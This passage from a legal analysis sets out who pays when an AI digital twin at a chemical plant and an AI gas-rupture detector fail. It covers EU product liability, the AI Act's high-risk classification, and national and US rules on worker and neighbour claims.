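|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's injury | €400,000 | Yes | Accident insurance or the employer, depending on the country |
| Neighbour's injury | €50,000 | Yes | Plant company, under national law |
| Neighbour's house | €30,000 | Yes | Plant company, under national law |
| Neighbour's business tools | €20,000 | No | Plant company, under national law |
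| Reactor and lost production | €17 million | No | Supplier, if the contract allows it; the company's insurer |

The directive covers €480,000 of the €17.5 million, or less than 3%. The plant company's own loss is by far the largest, and how much of it the company can recover depends on its contract with the AI supplier. Suppliers often limit their liability, sometimes to the fees paid, so the company needs to negotiate the limit before it buys.

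Whether the supplier pays even the €480,000 depends on why the twin was wrong. If the supplier maintained the twin remotely and missed signs of fouling, the product was probably defective. If the instructions told the plant company to update the cooling figure monthly and the company did not, the supplier has a good defence, although a court might ask why the software kept running on an old figure without a warning. If both were at fault, the supplier owes the injured people the full amount and can try to recover a share from the plant company.

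The company that made the language model could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. A court would have to decide whether a general-purpose model is defective because it sometimes proposes too small a cut, or whether the supplier is at fault for relying on it.

The worker's position varies most between countries. In Germany, for example, a statutory insurer pays for workplace injuries, and the employee usually can't sue the employer. The insurer can pursue the AI supplier instead.

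In the United States, the worker would normally receive workers' compensation and be unable to sue the employer, but could sue the supplier. The neighbour could sue both companies under state law. The plant company would again depend largely on its contract, because most states don't allow a business to sue in tort when a product damages only itself or causes lost profits. If the company had bought the AI separately and added it to an existing reactor, some courts would treat the reactor as other property and allow a claim for the damage to it. The EU directive gives businesses no such claim.

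### A rupture detector on a gas network

Suppose a gas supply network operator buys an AI in 2028, also of a new design. The AI monitors pressure and flow, and closes remote valves when it detects a broken pipe. It is meant to protect the network and the people near it, so it seems to be a safety component.

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft guidelines add the condition that the system is high-risk only if the company using it is a "critical entity", one that its government has formally designated as providing an essential service. The same AI on a small, undesignated network would fall outside the category, although a broken pipe is just as dangerous to the people living beside it. A designated company doesn't have to tell suppliers about its status and can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules when it buys.

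The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page don't draw a clear line between high-risk AI and other AI. Maintenance software for a gas pipeline is not high-risk if independent safety systems keep working. On an electricity grid, AI that finds anomalies to support decisions about shutdown is high-risk, but AI that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not. AI that closes valves on a gas network by itself should count as high-risk. If it only advised an operator to close them, a supplier could cite an example for either classification.

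If the system is high-risk, oversight and logging work much as they do at the chemical plant. The supplier designs the controls, and the network company assigns the people and retains the logs under its control. But the supplier can assess its own compliance, because the Act doesn't require an outside body for this category. Seveso III doesn't cover pipelines outside hazardous sites, so national gas safety law applies instead. In the United States, separate federal pipeline rules (49 CFR 192.631) require many gas companies to define in writing what their control-room staff may decide in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions.

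Suppose an excavator breaks a gas main. The AI misclassifies the fall in pressure as a surge in demand and leaves the valve open for 20 minutes. The gas ignites and injures one of the network's repair workers and a neighbour. Under the Product Liability Directive, the excavator's role in causing the leak wouldn't reduce any compensation the supplier owes the victims as the AI's manufacturer. The victims would still have to show that the AI was defective and that closing the valve sooner would have prevented at least some of their injuries. The supplier's logs of how the AI classified the pressure drop would be central to both points.

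National law would still govern the workers' insurance and the neighbour's claims against the network company. The network company would have to recover the cost of the damaged main and the lost gas from its insurer, the excavator's owner, or the supplier under its contract. None of this depends on whether the AI was high-risk. If the AI had only sent warnings and was not subject to the AI Act's main duties, the victims could still bring a product liability claim, but they could not use a breach of those duties to help prove the defect.
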